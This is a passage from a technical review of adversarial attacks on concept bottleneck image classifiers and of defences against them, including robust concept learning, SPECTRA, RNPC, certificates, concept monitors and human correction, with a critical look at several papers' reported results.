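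Automatic measures of distortion also rise with the budget. For the images in *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated pictures, structural similarity (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.85 at 8 levels to 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. The paper does not claim that any of these perturbations are imperceptible.

By these standards, the perturbations that Rasheed and colleagues used on CUB would be very hard to see, and Chen and Zhao's smallest ones on faces probably would be too. RNPC's largest advantage over NPC appears at 28 levels, where an attentive person would probably notice the alteration, although Chen and Zhao did not test this. The attack that preserved the concepts on CUB could change a pixel by at most 5.7 levels and often stopped sooner, so only some of its perturbations may have been visible.

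Sinha and colleagues erased 99% of the concepts on CUB with a perturbation that is either invisible or possibly quite conspicuous, depending on the unit of their caps on pixel change. If the caps are in brightness levels, no pixel changed by more than half a level. If they are on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel could change by up to 25 levels before the run ended. For the knee X-rays, the caps only make sense as brightness levels, and the smallest, 10, is already above the 8 levels at which people spotted most of the altered bird images.

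## Can the concept predictions themselves be protected?

Training on perturbed images can make concept predictions much harder to change. The main method, robust concept learning (RCL), reduced the success rate of erasure on bird photographs from 66% to 23%, but also made the model less accurate on unperturbed photographs. Some later concept-based defences protect only the category prediction.

Protecting the concepts and protecting the category are different aims because an attack can change either one without changing the other. How much each failure matters depends on the use. Only the category matters for sorting bird photographs by species. A doctor grading knee X-rays with a model that protects only the category gets the right severity grade but may treat a bone spur that isn't there. If the model protects only the concepts, the doctor can still grade the knee from them, but this takes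 expertise and saves little work. Sinha and colleagues therefore rate their bird and digit datasets as low-risk and the knee X-rays as high-risk.

### Training on perturbed images

Sinha and colleagues proposed RCL in the same paper as their attacks. They blame the attacks' success on gaps in the training data. Photographs of black-winged birds, for example, cover only some of the possible sizes and shapes, and an attacker can exploit the rest. RCL tries to fill these gaps with perturbed images. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

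1. Compute the category loss and the concept loss on the original images.
2. In an inner loop, move every pixel repeatedly by a small step in the direction that raises the concept loss, within a perturbation budget.
3. Compute the concept loss on the perturbed images, using the original annotations. This is the adversarial loss.
4. In the outer loop, adjust the model's weights to reduce

γ × category loss + λ × concept loss + α × adversarial loss.

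In the four-pixel example from the first section, the recogniser's score for "bone spur" was 10x₁ − 10x₂ + 10x₃ − 8x₄, and a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel could lower it from 1 to −0.14. RCL trains on that perturbed image with the annotation "spur present". Suppose the weights shrink to 6, −6, 6 and −4. The original image still scores 1, but a perturbation of the same size can now lower the score only to 0.34, so the recogniser still predicts a spur.

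RCL-Hybrid uses the hybrid schedule described earlier, so γ is 0 in the first half of training and 1 in the second half, which also has a lower learning rate. The model is meant to learn robust concepts before the category can influence them.

The paper's main text defines the adversarial loss as the concept loss on the perturbed images, as above, but its pseudocode uses the category loss. The main text is probably correct. The pseudocode's version would reward a model for keeping the category right even if the concepts were wrong, and it would bring the category back into the first half of training, before the category predictor has learned anything.

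### What robust concept learning gains and costs

The table compares models with and without RCL at the default budget. The last four rows give errors on unperturbed images.

| Measure | Joint | RCL-Joint | Hybrid | RCL-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased, ConceptMNIST | 67% | 22% | 51% | 18% |
| Erased, CUB | 66% | 32% | 59% | 23% |
| Erased, OAI | 62% | 5% | 54% | 1% |
| Introduced, ConceptMNIST | 114% | 18% | 102% | 13% |
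| Introduced, CUB | 33% | 13% | 31% | 23% |
| Jaccard similarity after confounding, CUB | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Average change after confounding, OAI | 0.57 | 0.0058 | 0.70 | 0.0019 |
| Category error, CUB | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Concept error, CUB | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Category error, OAI | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Concept error, OAI | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

RCL reduced the success of every attack, and its advantage over the undefended joint model persisted at larger budgets. Most of the gain comes from the perturbed images, since the hybrid schedule alone helps much less. With RCL, the hybrid schedule did better than joint training in most tests but worse against introduction on CUB. Sinha and colleagues say the hybrid schedule clearly outperforms both joint and sequential training, but they report no sequential model trained with RCL, and the undefended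 sequential model resisted erasure at least as well as the undefended hybrid.

They also describe the errors of the standard and RCL models as similar. This holds for the digits, but on CUB the category error rose from 0.19 in the joint model to 0.28 in RCL-Hybrid. RCL-Hybrid's concept error of 0.18 means about 20 wrong concepts per unperturbed photograph, compared with 15 for the joint model and 8 for the sequential one. The erasure rate doesn't include these mistakes, because it only measures whether an attack changes what the model already predicts. Someone who expects attacks to be rare may therefore get a more accurate description from the undefended sequential model.

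The knee results are the most impressive but the least certain. Confounding moved the concepts about 300 times less than in the joint model. The recogniser probably hasn't just stopped responding to the image, since its error on unperturbed X-rays fell. But the attack may have got stuck or ended early. Sinha and colleagues don't report using random restarts or a different attack method on the same model, either of which could have revealed this.

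RCL's inner loop raises the error of all the concepts together, whereas the training that Chen and Zhao used against attack propagation targets one attribute at a time.

### SPECTRA

Sridhar proposed SPECTRA in May 2026. The attacker he considers changes the concept scores to make the model predict a particular wrong category. In his example, the model classifies a hawk as a crane because "curved beak" turns into "straight beak". The attack can succeed without any concept crossing the threshold.

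SPECTRA builds on the distance G/‖w‖₂ from the previous section, which is how far the concept scores must move before a rival draws level with the predicted category. For the song sparrow, this was 1.19. Let ρ be the shortest such distance to any rival. SPECTRA trains the model to minimise

concept loss + category loss + λₛ × (−log(1 + ρ²)).

If training doubled the sparrow's distance, the logarithmic term would fall from −0.88 to −1.90. A larger λₛ gives this term more influence.

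SPECTRA calculates ρ from the annotated concepts instead of the recogniser's predictions. The extra term therefore depends only on the category predictor, and its gradient never reaches the recogniser, so the term does not train the recogniser to detect concepts, such as a sparrow's stripes, in perturbed images.

Sridhar tested SPECTRA on 15 of the 200 CUB species, with all 312 original concepts. The table shows the distances he reports.

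| λₛ | Accuracy | Distance needed to change the category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |

His abstract reports an increase in distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and an accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but these figures come from different models. The model with a distance of 4,250 lost 10.6 points of accuracy, and the model that lost about 2 points had a distance of 14.30.

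The largest distances are also impossible. Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so no two lists of 312 scores can be further apart than √312, or about 17.7. If a model assigns different categories to two lists, every list is within 17.7 of one with a different category. A model with 61.6% accuracy on 15 species must output several categories, so the distance to the nearest list with a different category can't be 4,250. A distance of 14.30 is possible in principle, but an attacker would have to switch about 204 concept scores from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Two birds are unlikely to differ in that many concepts, since most of them are alternatives, such as the possible wing colours.

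One of Sridhar's two formulas for the attack could explain the inflated numbers. It requires the target species to beat every other species by exactly the same small margin, although at least that margin would be enough. The attack then has to raise the scores of species that are already far behind, and the required change becomes very large if two species have almost the same weights. He doesn't say which formula produced the table.

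Sridhar's argument that SPECTRA also protects against changes to the image has a gap too. His lower limit on the pixel perturbation, ρ/L, is correct, but SPECTRA does nothing to keep L small. He also wrongly claims that a larger concept change always needs a larger pixel change. Suppose changing one pixel shifts "striped chest" by ten times as much, and changing another shifts "long tail" by the same amount. Lowering "striped chest" by 1 then takes a pixel change of 0.1, while lowering "long tail" by only 0.5 takes a pixel change of 0.5.

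The tests on perturbed photographs consist of two examples. In one, PGD made the undefended model classify a black-footed albatross as a least auklet. In the other, noise made it classify a sooty albatross as a Laysan albatross. SPECTRA classified both correctly. Sridhar lists concept error among his measures but gives no values for it, so his results contain no evidence that the concept predictions became more robust.

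He describes the concept layer as a "previously unexplored attack surface", although Sinha and colleagues had published their attacks and RCL more than three years earlier. SPECTRA adds an attempt to increase the smallest shift in the concept layer that changes the category, so it defends the category prediction.

### Certificates for concepts

The certificates of Zhang and colleagues guarantee the category prediction, and no published certificate seems to cover a CBM's concept predictions. Randomised smoothing could provide one by adding noise to the pixels of many copies of the image and taking a separate vote on each concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the winning answer's share of the votes. If σ is 0.25 and the model predicts a striped chest in 90% of the noisy copies, no perturbation with a 2-norm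 below 0.32 can change the result of that vote.

This radius is small for a large photograph. Changing every value of a CUB photograph by the common budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation with a 2-norm of about 16. A certificate for all 112 concept predictions together would also be limited to the smallest of their radii, which belongs to the least certain concept.

### Detecting concepts that do not fit

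A monitor can warn the user when the concept predictions look implausible, without changing them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, suggested recording the usual concept scores for each category and raising an alert when the scores for new images depart from them. In a small experiment, images perturbed so that a network classified them as zebras had a different distribution of stripe scores from images of real zebras. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) develops a detector based on shifts in concepts and tests it against six standard attacks. The detector compares an image with the label that the attack produced, so it may miss an attack that leaves the label correct.

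Logical rules can catch some of those attacks. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, discuss rules such as "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". An attacker who erases the octagon prediction but keeps the stop-sign prediction breaks this rule, so a monitor could raise an alarm. But the rule "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign" would raise no alarm in the same case, because a rule of this form is satisfied whenever its first half is false. Dankworth and colleagues note that a model can score perfectly on rules of this second form by never detecting the concepts.

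They use the rules to attack and retrain networks rather than to monitor them. Their attack gives each rule a degree of truth and runs PGD to lower it. The octagon rule means "octagonal or not a stop sign", and its truth is the larger of the scores for "octagonal" and "not a stop sign". If "octagonal" has 0.9 and "stop sign" has 0.95, the truth is max(0.9, 0.05) = 0.9, so the attack starts by lowering the "octagonal" score. Retraining on images from this attack raised a road-sign network's category score (F1) under ordinary PGD from 0 to 0.938, compared with 0.943 after retraining on ordinary PGD images. For another network, the scores after retraining were 0.689 and 0.866, respectively. The concept classifiers stayed fixed during retraining, and the paper does not report concept accuracy under attack.

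A monitor that only detects errors can handle more of them than a system that corrects them. In MNIST-Add3, any two permitted combinations differ in all three digits, so RNPC can correct one wrong digit, but a monitor can detect two. If an attack turns 6-3-7 into 0-2-7, RNPC outputs the wrong sum, while a monitor would detect that 0-2-7 is not a permitted combination and warn the user. It would miss the attack only if the attack changed all three digits and produced another permitted combination.

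Real images are less orderly. On CUB, the joint model of Sinha and colleagues gets about 15 concepts wrong on an ordinary photograph, so a monitor strict enough to notice one erased concept would flag almost every bird. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) found similar limits with a program that checks whether the objects in a scene belong together. The program missed an attack that turned a keyboard into a laptop, because another laptop nearby made the result plausible. It also had trouble with attacks that hide an object, which resemble concept erasure, and it raised false alarms for unusual but genuine scenes. The paper argues that an attacker who has to keep the scene consistent faces an extra constraint and probably has to work harder. The same should apply to an attacker who has to produce a believable list of concepts.

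### Correcting attacked concepts by hand

A person who looks at the picture can correct a wrong concept prediction, whatever caused the error. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment on ordinary images that raised the score of every concept annotated as present. Category accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB and from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet. On CUB, the corrections fixed 60.67% of the wrong category predictions but made 9.92% of the correct ones wrong.

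An attack can make this side effect worse. Suppose the song sparrow's score gap is 4, and an attacker erases "striped chest", "brown wings" and "cone-shaped beak", which lowers the gap to −1. To keep the category, the attacker adds two false concepts that each favour the song sparrow by 1, which raises the gap to 1. If a user then deletes the two false concepts but overlooks the three missing ones, the gap falls back to −1, and the model predicts the wrong species even though the description is now more accurate.

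Finding the right concepts to check is also difficult. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits the number of corrections per image and notes that their value depends on which images and concepts people are asked to check. Someone who checks two of CUB's 112 concepts at random has less than a 2% chance of picking a particular erased one. Checking the concepts with scores closest to the 0.5 threshold first would help against the erasure attack of Sinha and colleagues, which stops as soon as a score falls below that threshold. An attacker who knew about this ordering could continue until the score was much lower.

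No published study seems to have tested real users on adversarially perturbed images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) examines corrections under distribution shifts, when images differ from the training data without an attack. Chen and Zhao tested their causal circuits under attack but simulated the corrections. Bogani and colleagues studied real users but showed them unattacked photographs. Sinha and Zhang still list the effectiveness of human correction as an open question.

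Protecting the category prediction can also make correcting the concepts less useful. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that relied more on information outside the named concepts lost less accuracy when the researchers entered wrong concepts, but also gained less when they entered the right ones. The researchers acknowledge that differences in the size of the concept layer could explain part of this. Still, in any such model, if an attacker's false concepts barely change the category prediction, a doctor's corrections will have little effect too.

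## Does protection against a known type of perturbation hold against an unknown one?

Protection often weakens when the type of perturbation changes, and sometimes a defence makes a model more vulnerable to types the defence was not designed for. No published study of concept models seems to distinguish between known and unknown types, so the evidence comes from related systems and from tests that changed the type of perturbation for other reasons.

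### What makes a type known?

A type of perturbation combines a norm or other limit on the change, a method for finding the change, and a target. A type is known if the developers of a defence designed it for that type or trained it on that type, and unknown if it played no part in their work. RCL trains on infinity-norm perturbations that raise the concept loss, so its unknown types would include perturbations with a limited 2-norm, rotations of the image, and attacks on the category.

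A larger budget in the same norm is an intermediate case between known and unknown perturbations. It includes every perturbation that the smaller budget allows, plus others that the defence has not been exposed to.

This distinction concerns what the defender prepared for. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows about the model, so all four combinations are possible:

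| | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Known type** | Infinity-norm PGD on the concepts of an RCL model, using its own gradients | The same attack, computed on a different network |
| **Unknown type** | 2-norm PGD on the concepts of an RCL model, using its own gradients | Artificial fog, adjusted to fool a different network |

### Why one norm does not cover another

On a CUB photograph, a perturbation within an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 can have a 2-norm of about 16. Changing 100 values by 0.5 gives a 2-norm of 5 but exceeds the infinity-norm budget about 16 times over, so a defence that is perfect within that budget may still fail against it. Spatial changes can exceed the budget by even more. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it by 1, the largest change possible, although the picture looks almost the same.

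Training a model against perturbations bounded in one norm can also make it more vulnerable to perturbations bounded in another. In the four-pixel example, the recogniser predicts a bone spur if its score is above 0. The table compares the original recogniser with two hardened ones. All three give the unperturbed image a score of 1.

| Pixel weights | Lowest score, infinity-norm budget 0.03 | Lowest score, 2-norm budget 0.05 |
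|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, 10, −8 (original) | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| 6, −6, 6, −4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 16, −14, 0, 0 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

Both hardened recognisers resist the infinity-norm attack. The one in the second row is also more robust than the original in the 2-norm, but the one in the third row stops detecting the spur under a 2-norm attack that the original survives. This is because an infinity-norm attack can lower the score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, while a 2-norm attack can lower it by the budget times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The third-row recogniser relies on two pixels instead of four, which reduces the sum of the absolute weights from 38 to 30 but raises the square root of the sum of the squared weights from 19.1 to 21.3.

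### Evidence from road signs and hardened classifiers

Gürel and colleagues write that robustness to one type of attack typically does not carry over to others, citing Schott and colleagues (2018) and Kang and colleagues (2019). Their own experiments come closest to testing a system that uses concepts against both known and unknown types of perturbation. They compared KEMLP, which checks a road sign's category against its shape and contents, with networks hardened against norm-bounded perturbations or against patches that cover part of the image. They tested all of them on physical alterations of the signs, norm-bounded perturbations, natural corruptions, and "unforeseen" attacks designed by Kang and colleagues.

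In a black-box test with the unforeseen attacks, the hardened networks did worse than the plain network against artificial fog. They did better against Gabor noise, which covers the image with a striped texture, and elastic distortion, which bends it locally.

Gürel and colleagues report that KEMLP was much more robust than the hardened networks, but its protection also depends on the type of attack. Their proof describes the octagon detector by how often it correctly finds no octagon on other signs and how often it misses the octagon on a real stop sign. Both rates apply to a particular distribution of attacked images, so a new type of attack can change them.

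Suppose the main network has a weight of 2 and the rule that stop signs are octagonal has a weight of 3, as in the earlier example. If an unknown distortion bends the signs' edges so that the detector misses 60% of the octagons, the rule will override the main network on those stop signs, even when the main network is right. The tests also measured only the category prediction, so they do not show whether the shape and content detectors stayed accurate.

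Rasheed and colleagues varied the attack method on actual CBMs, though they did not present this as a test of unknown perturbation types. After adversarial training on ConceptMNIST, a different model tended to do best under each of the three attacks, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

Types of perturbation that have different targets can overlap. Dankworth and colleagues show that an ordinary attack on the category is a special case of their attack on logical rules. If a network has been retrained on perturbations that break such rules, an attack on the category may therefore not be an entirely unknown type.

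Despite these differences, researchers often treat robustness as one property. Sinha and Zhang's survey compares improved concept-based models using a single column for "perturbation robustness", which cannot show whether a model resists one type of perturbation but fails against another.

### Which types has each defence faced?

| Defence | Designed for or trained on | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|
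| RCL | Infinity-norm perturbations that raise the concept loss | Infinity-norm attacks on concepts with the category held fixed |
| RNPC's pooling rule | A limited number of wrong attributes, with no perturbed images | Infinity-norm PGD, 2-norm PGD and Carlini-Wagner, all aimed at attributes |
| RNPC with a hardened recogniser | Perturbations aimed at one random attribute | Infinity-norm PGD aimed at one attribute |
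| SPECTRA | 2-norm changes to the concept scores | The same kind of change, plus two perturbed photographs |

RCL's test attacks differ somewhat from its training perturbations because they target particular concepts and are designed to leave the category unchanged. RCL made all these attacks less successful, so some of its protection carries over from one target to another within the same norm. Sinha and colleagues describe the training perturbations as simulating a weak attacker, which suggests that the test attacks were stronger. They do not give the training budget, so it is unclear which test budgets exceeded it.

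They report no tests of RCL under another norm or against spatial changes. They also report attacking the category alone only on the undefended joint model, so it is unknown whether RCL makes a CBM's category prediction easier or harder to attack directly.

Chen and Zhao did not train RNPC's pooling rule on perturbed images, and the rule does not refer to any norm, so every norm and method in their tests counts as unknown for the rule. However, the rule relies on the assumption that only a few attributes are wrong. A new type of perturbation threatens RNPC mainly if it spoils more attributes at once or a more harmful combination of them. The version with a hardened recogniser is different, because its training perturbations resemble the ones in the test.

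### RNPC under 2-norm attacks

Chen and Zhao repeated their single-attribute attacks with 2-norm PGD, using bounds from 3 to 11 for the digits and from 1 to 5 for the faces. Each attack took 50 steps, each one-tenth the size of the bound. The table also includes their Carlini-Wagner tests.

| Dataset | 2-norm PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | RNPC well ahead of NPC at larger bounds | Both close to 100% |
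| MNIST-Add5 | At a bound of 11, RNPC above 80% and NPC below 60% | RNPC close to 100%, while NPC declines as the attack gets stronger |
| CelebA-Syn | About the same | Both close to 100% |

The ordinary CBM and DCR had lower category accuracy than NPC and RNPC at every 2-norm bound. The models ranked in the same order as in the infinity-norm tests, which is good evidence that the pooling rule's benefit does not depend on one norm. There are no 2-norm results for the road signs, where attack propagation had removed RNPC's advantage over NPC.

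On MNIST-Add5, NPC appears to have lost less accuracy under the largest 2-norm attack, with a bound of 11, than under the largest infinity-norm attack, with a bound of 0.10, which reduced its accuracy to below 40%. This is surprising given those bounds. If each digit keeps its original 28 by 28 pixels in three colour channels, an image of five digits has 11,760 values. An infinity-norm perturbation of 0.10 then has a 2-norm of at most 10.8, so the 2-norm bound allows all such perturbations and many others.

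One possible explanation is that the two attacks, which both target a digit rather than the sum, affect the other four digits differently. Infinity-norm PGD changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, including those in the other digits. 2-norm PGD changes pixels in proportion to their influence on the attacked digit, so it would do less accidental damage to the others and leave NPC with more correct evidence. Chen and Zhao do not report the accuracy of the other digits under this attack, so the explanation is untested.

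To check their theorem about differential privacy, they also ran 2-norm PGD on versions of NPC and RNPC that add random noise to the image and average the attribute probabilities over 20 draws. The noise generally lowered accuracy under attack, but RNPC still did better than NPC. With a bound of 3, ε = 0.5 and their example value of δ = 0.01, the printed formula for the noise gives a standard deviation of about 18.6 per pixel value. That would completely hide the digits on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment probably used a different scale or a different amount of noise.

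### Why the Carlini-Wagner test is weak

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the shortest perturbation that makes a prediction wrong. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × (a penalty for every prediction that is still correct),

where c sets how much success matters compared with size. If c is too small, the attack leaves the prediction correct. If c is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary. The attack therefore runs several times with different values of c and uses a binary search to choose the next one.

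Chen and Zhao ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with only 10 optimisation steps per run and a step size of 0.01. Their PGD attacks used five times as many steps, and the concept attacks of Sinha and colleagues used up to thousands. To make the Carlini-Wagner attack stronger, Chen and Zhao increased the number of binary search rounds from 3 to 11 for the digits and from 1 to 5 for the faces. More rounds try more values of c, but each run still ends after 10 steps, so it may stop before the attribute becomes wrong when a longer run could have succeeded.

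We can't tell how often this happened, because Chen and Zhao report the accuracy of the attacked attribute only for infinity-norm PGD. An adversarial accuracy of nearly 100% could mean that the model predicted the right category despite a wrong digit, or that the digit was never wrong.

Even a successful run is a mild test of the category predictor. Suppose the attack on the image of 6-3-7 lowers the probability that the first digit is 6 from 0.98 to 0.49 and raises the probability that it is 0 to 0.51. The digit is now wrong, and the attack goes no further because its objective penalizes larger changes. The correct combination still has a probability of 0.47, compared with 0.49 for 0-3-7. If NPC's circuit treats 0-3-7 as before, giving category 16 a probability of 0.2 and category 6 a probability of 0.7, NPC assigns 0.57 to 16 and 0.34 to 6, so it gets the category right without any pooling.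 PGD, by contrast, keeps increasing the error for as long as the budget allows.

The MNIST-Add5 result is more informative because NPC lost accuracy there, which means the attack must have changed the digit predictions. RNPC uses the same recogniser, so pooling evidently kept those changes from lowering its accuracy.

### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account and targets the whole defended model. Gürel and colleagues note that such attacks have already broken several published defences. An adaptive attack can use a familiar norm and method and still be of an unknown type because of its target.

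The requirement is partly met for RCL, which changes only the weights of the CBM, so a white-box attack on the concept scores already uses the defended weights. It is not met for RNPC, because Chen and Zhao's attacker maximises the average error of the chosen attributes, an objective that does not include the pooling rule.

An adaptive attacker would instead lower RNPC's final score for the correct category. Ordinary PGD can do this because the score is made of sums and products of the recogniser's probabilities, so it has a gradient. The table compares two outcomes for 6-3-7, with all the remaining probability again going to the digits of 0-2-4.

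| Probability of each correct digit | Probability near 6-3-7 | RNPC's category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 16 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.98 | 0.43 | 6 |

An attack on the first digit alone would keep reducing 0.05 towards zero, which barely affects the category. An attack through the pooling rule would move on to the second digit and favour wrong digits that lead to the same rival category. Chen and Zhao attacked several digits at once, but their objective rewards all wrong values equally, so 1-2-7, which RNPC ignores, counts as much as 0-2-7, which RNPC assigns to the wrong category. They report no attack on the category through the pooling rule, so their results probably overstate how well RNPC would resist one.

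For the noisy versions of NPC and RNPC, the gradient for one draw of the noise may be a poor guide to the average over 20 draws. A fair attack would also average the gradients over many draws, and Chen and Zhao do not say whether theirs did.

Sridhar tests SPECTRA with a formula that uses the defended model's own category weights, which makes the attack adaptive within the concept layer. But the attack skips the recogniser, so the concept scores it requires may be impossible to produce by changing the photograph. A complete test would follow the gradient from the rival species' score back to the pixels.

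His two photographs do not fill this gap. One has a PGD perturbation with a budget of 0.1 on the bird's tail, and the other has noise with a budget of 0.4 on the bird's breast. He shows only one perturbed version of each photograph, with the outputs of both the undefended model and SPECTRA. The PGD perturbation may therefore have been computed on the undefended model, in which case SPECTRA was tested only against a transfer attack.

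Sridhar also mentions that 73% of attacks transferred between architectures and that attacks designed for linear category predictors were more than 85% effective against nonlinear ones. He describes no experiment behind either figure. Both concern whether attacks transfer between models, not whether a defence against one type of perturbation works against another. He leaves black-box and physical attacks to future work.

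### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would fix the defence first and then attack it with types that its developers had not used. At a minimum, it would vary the following:

- **The norm.** The infinity norm and the 2-norm allow many small changes. A limit on the number of altered pixels would add perturbations that are large but confined to a few places.
- **Spatial changes.** Small rotations, shifts and elastic distortions move features without necessarily changing which concepts are present.
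- **Semantic changes.** An image generator can alter a bird's background, pose or plumage. Tests of this kind, like those of Zhang and colleagues, supplement attacks on pixels but do not replace them.
- **The target.** Separate attacks would aim at the concepts, at the category with the concepts held fixed, at the concepts with the category held fixed, and at both together.

To test the concepts alone, a tester could use the squared-difference objective of Peng and colleagues. The attack has to start from a slightly altered image, because the objective and its gradient are both zero at the original image and PGD would have no direction to follow.

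Semantic changes need new annotations. If the generator turns a red wing brown, a recogniser that reports a brown wing is correct, but scoring it against the old annotation would wrongly count this as an error. Spatial changes and fog can cause the same problem by pushing a feature out of the frame or hiding it.

Budgets for different types of perturbation have no common scale. A 2-norm of 5, for example, has no known equivalent in degrees of rotation. One solution is to set each budget by its effect on an undefended model, for example at the point where half of the attacked concepts are wrong. The attacks on the defended model are then comparable in strength, and a low success rate is less likely to result from a weak setting, such as 10 steps of Carlini-Wagner. Each attack should also target the complete defended model, with several random starts and enough steps that adding more no longer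 raises the success rate.

The developers could test the defence against each unknown type only once. If they adjust the defence after it fails against fog and then test it on fog again, fog is a known type in the second test.
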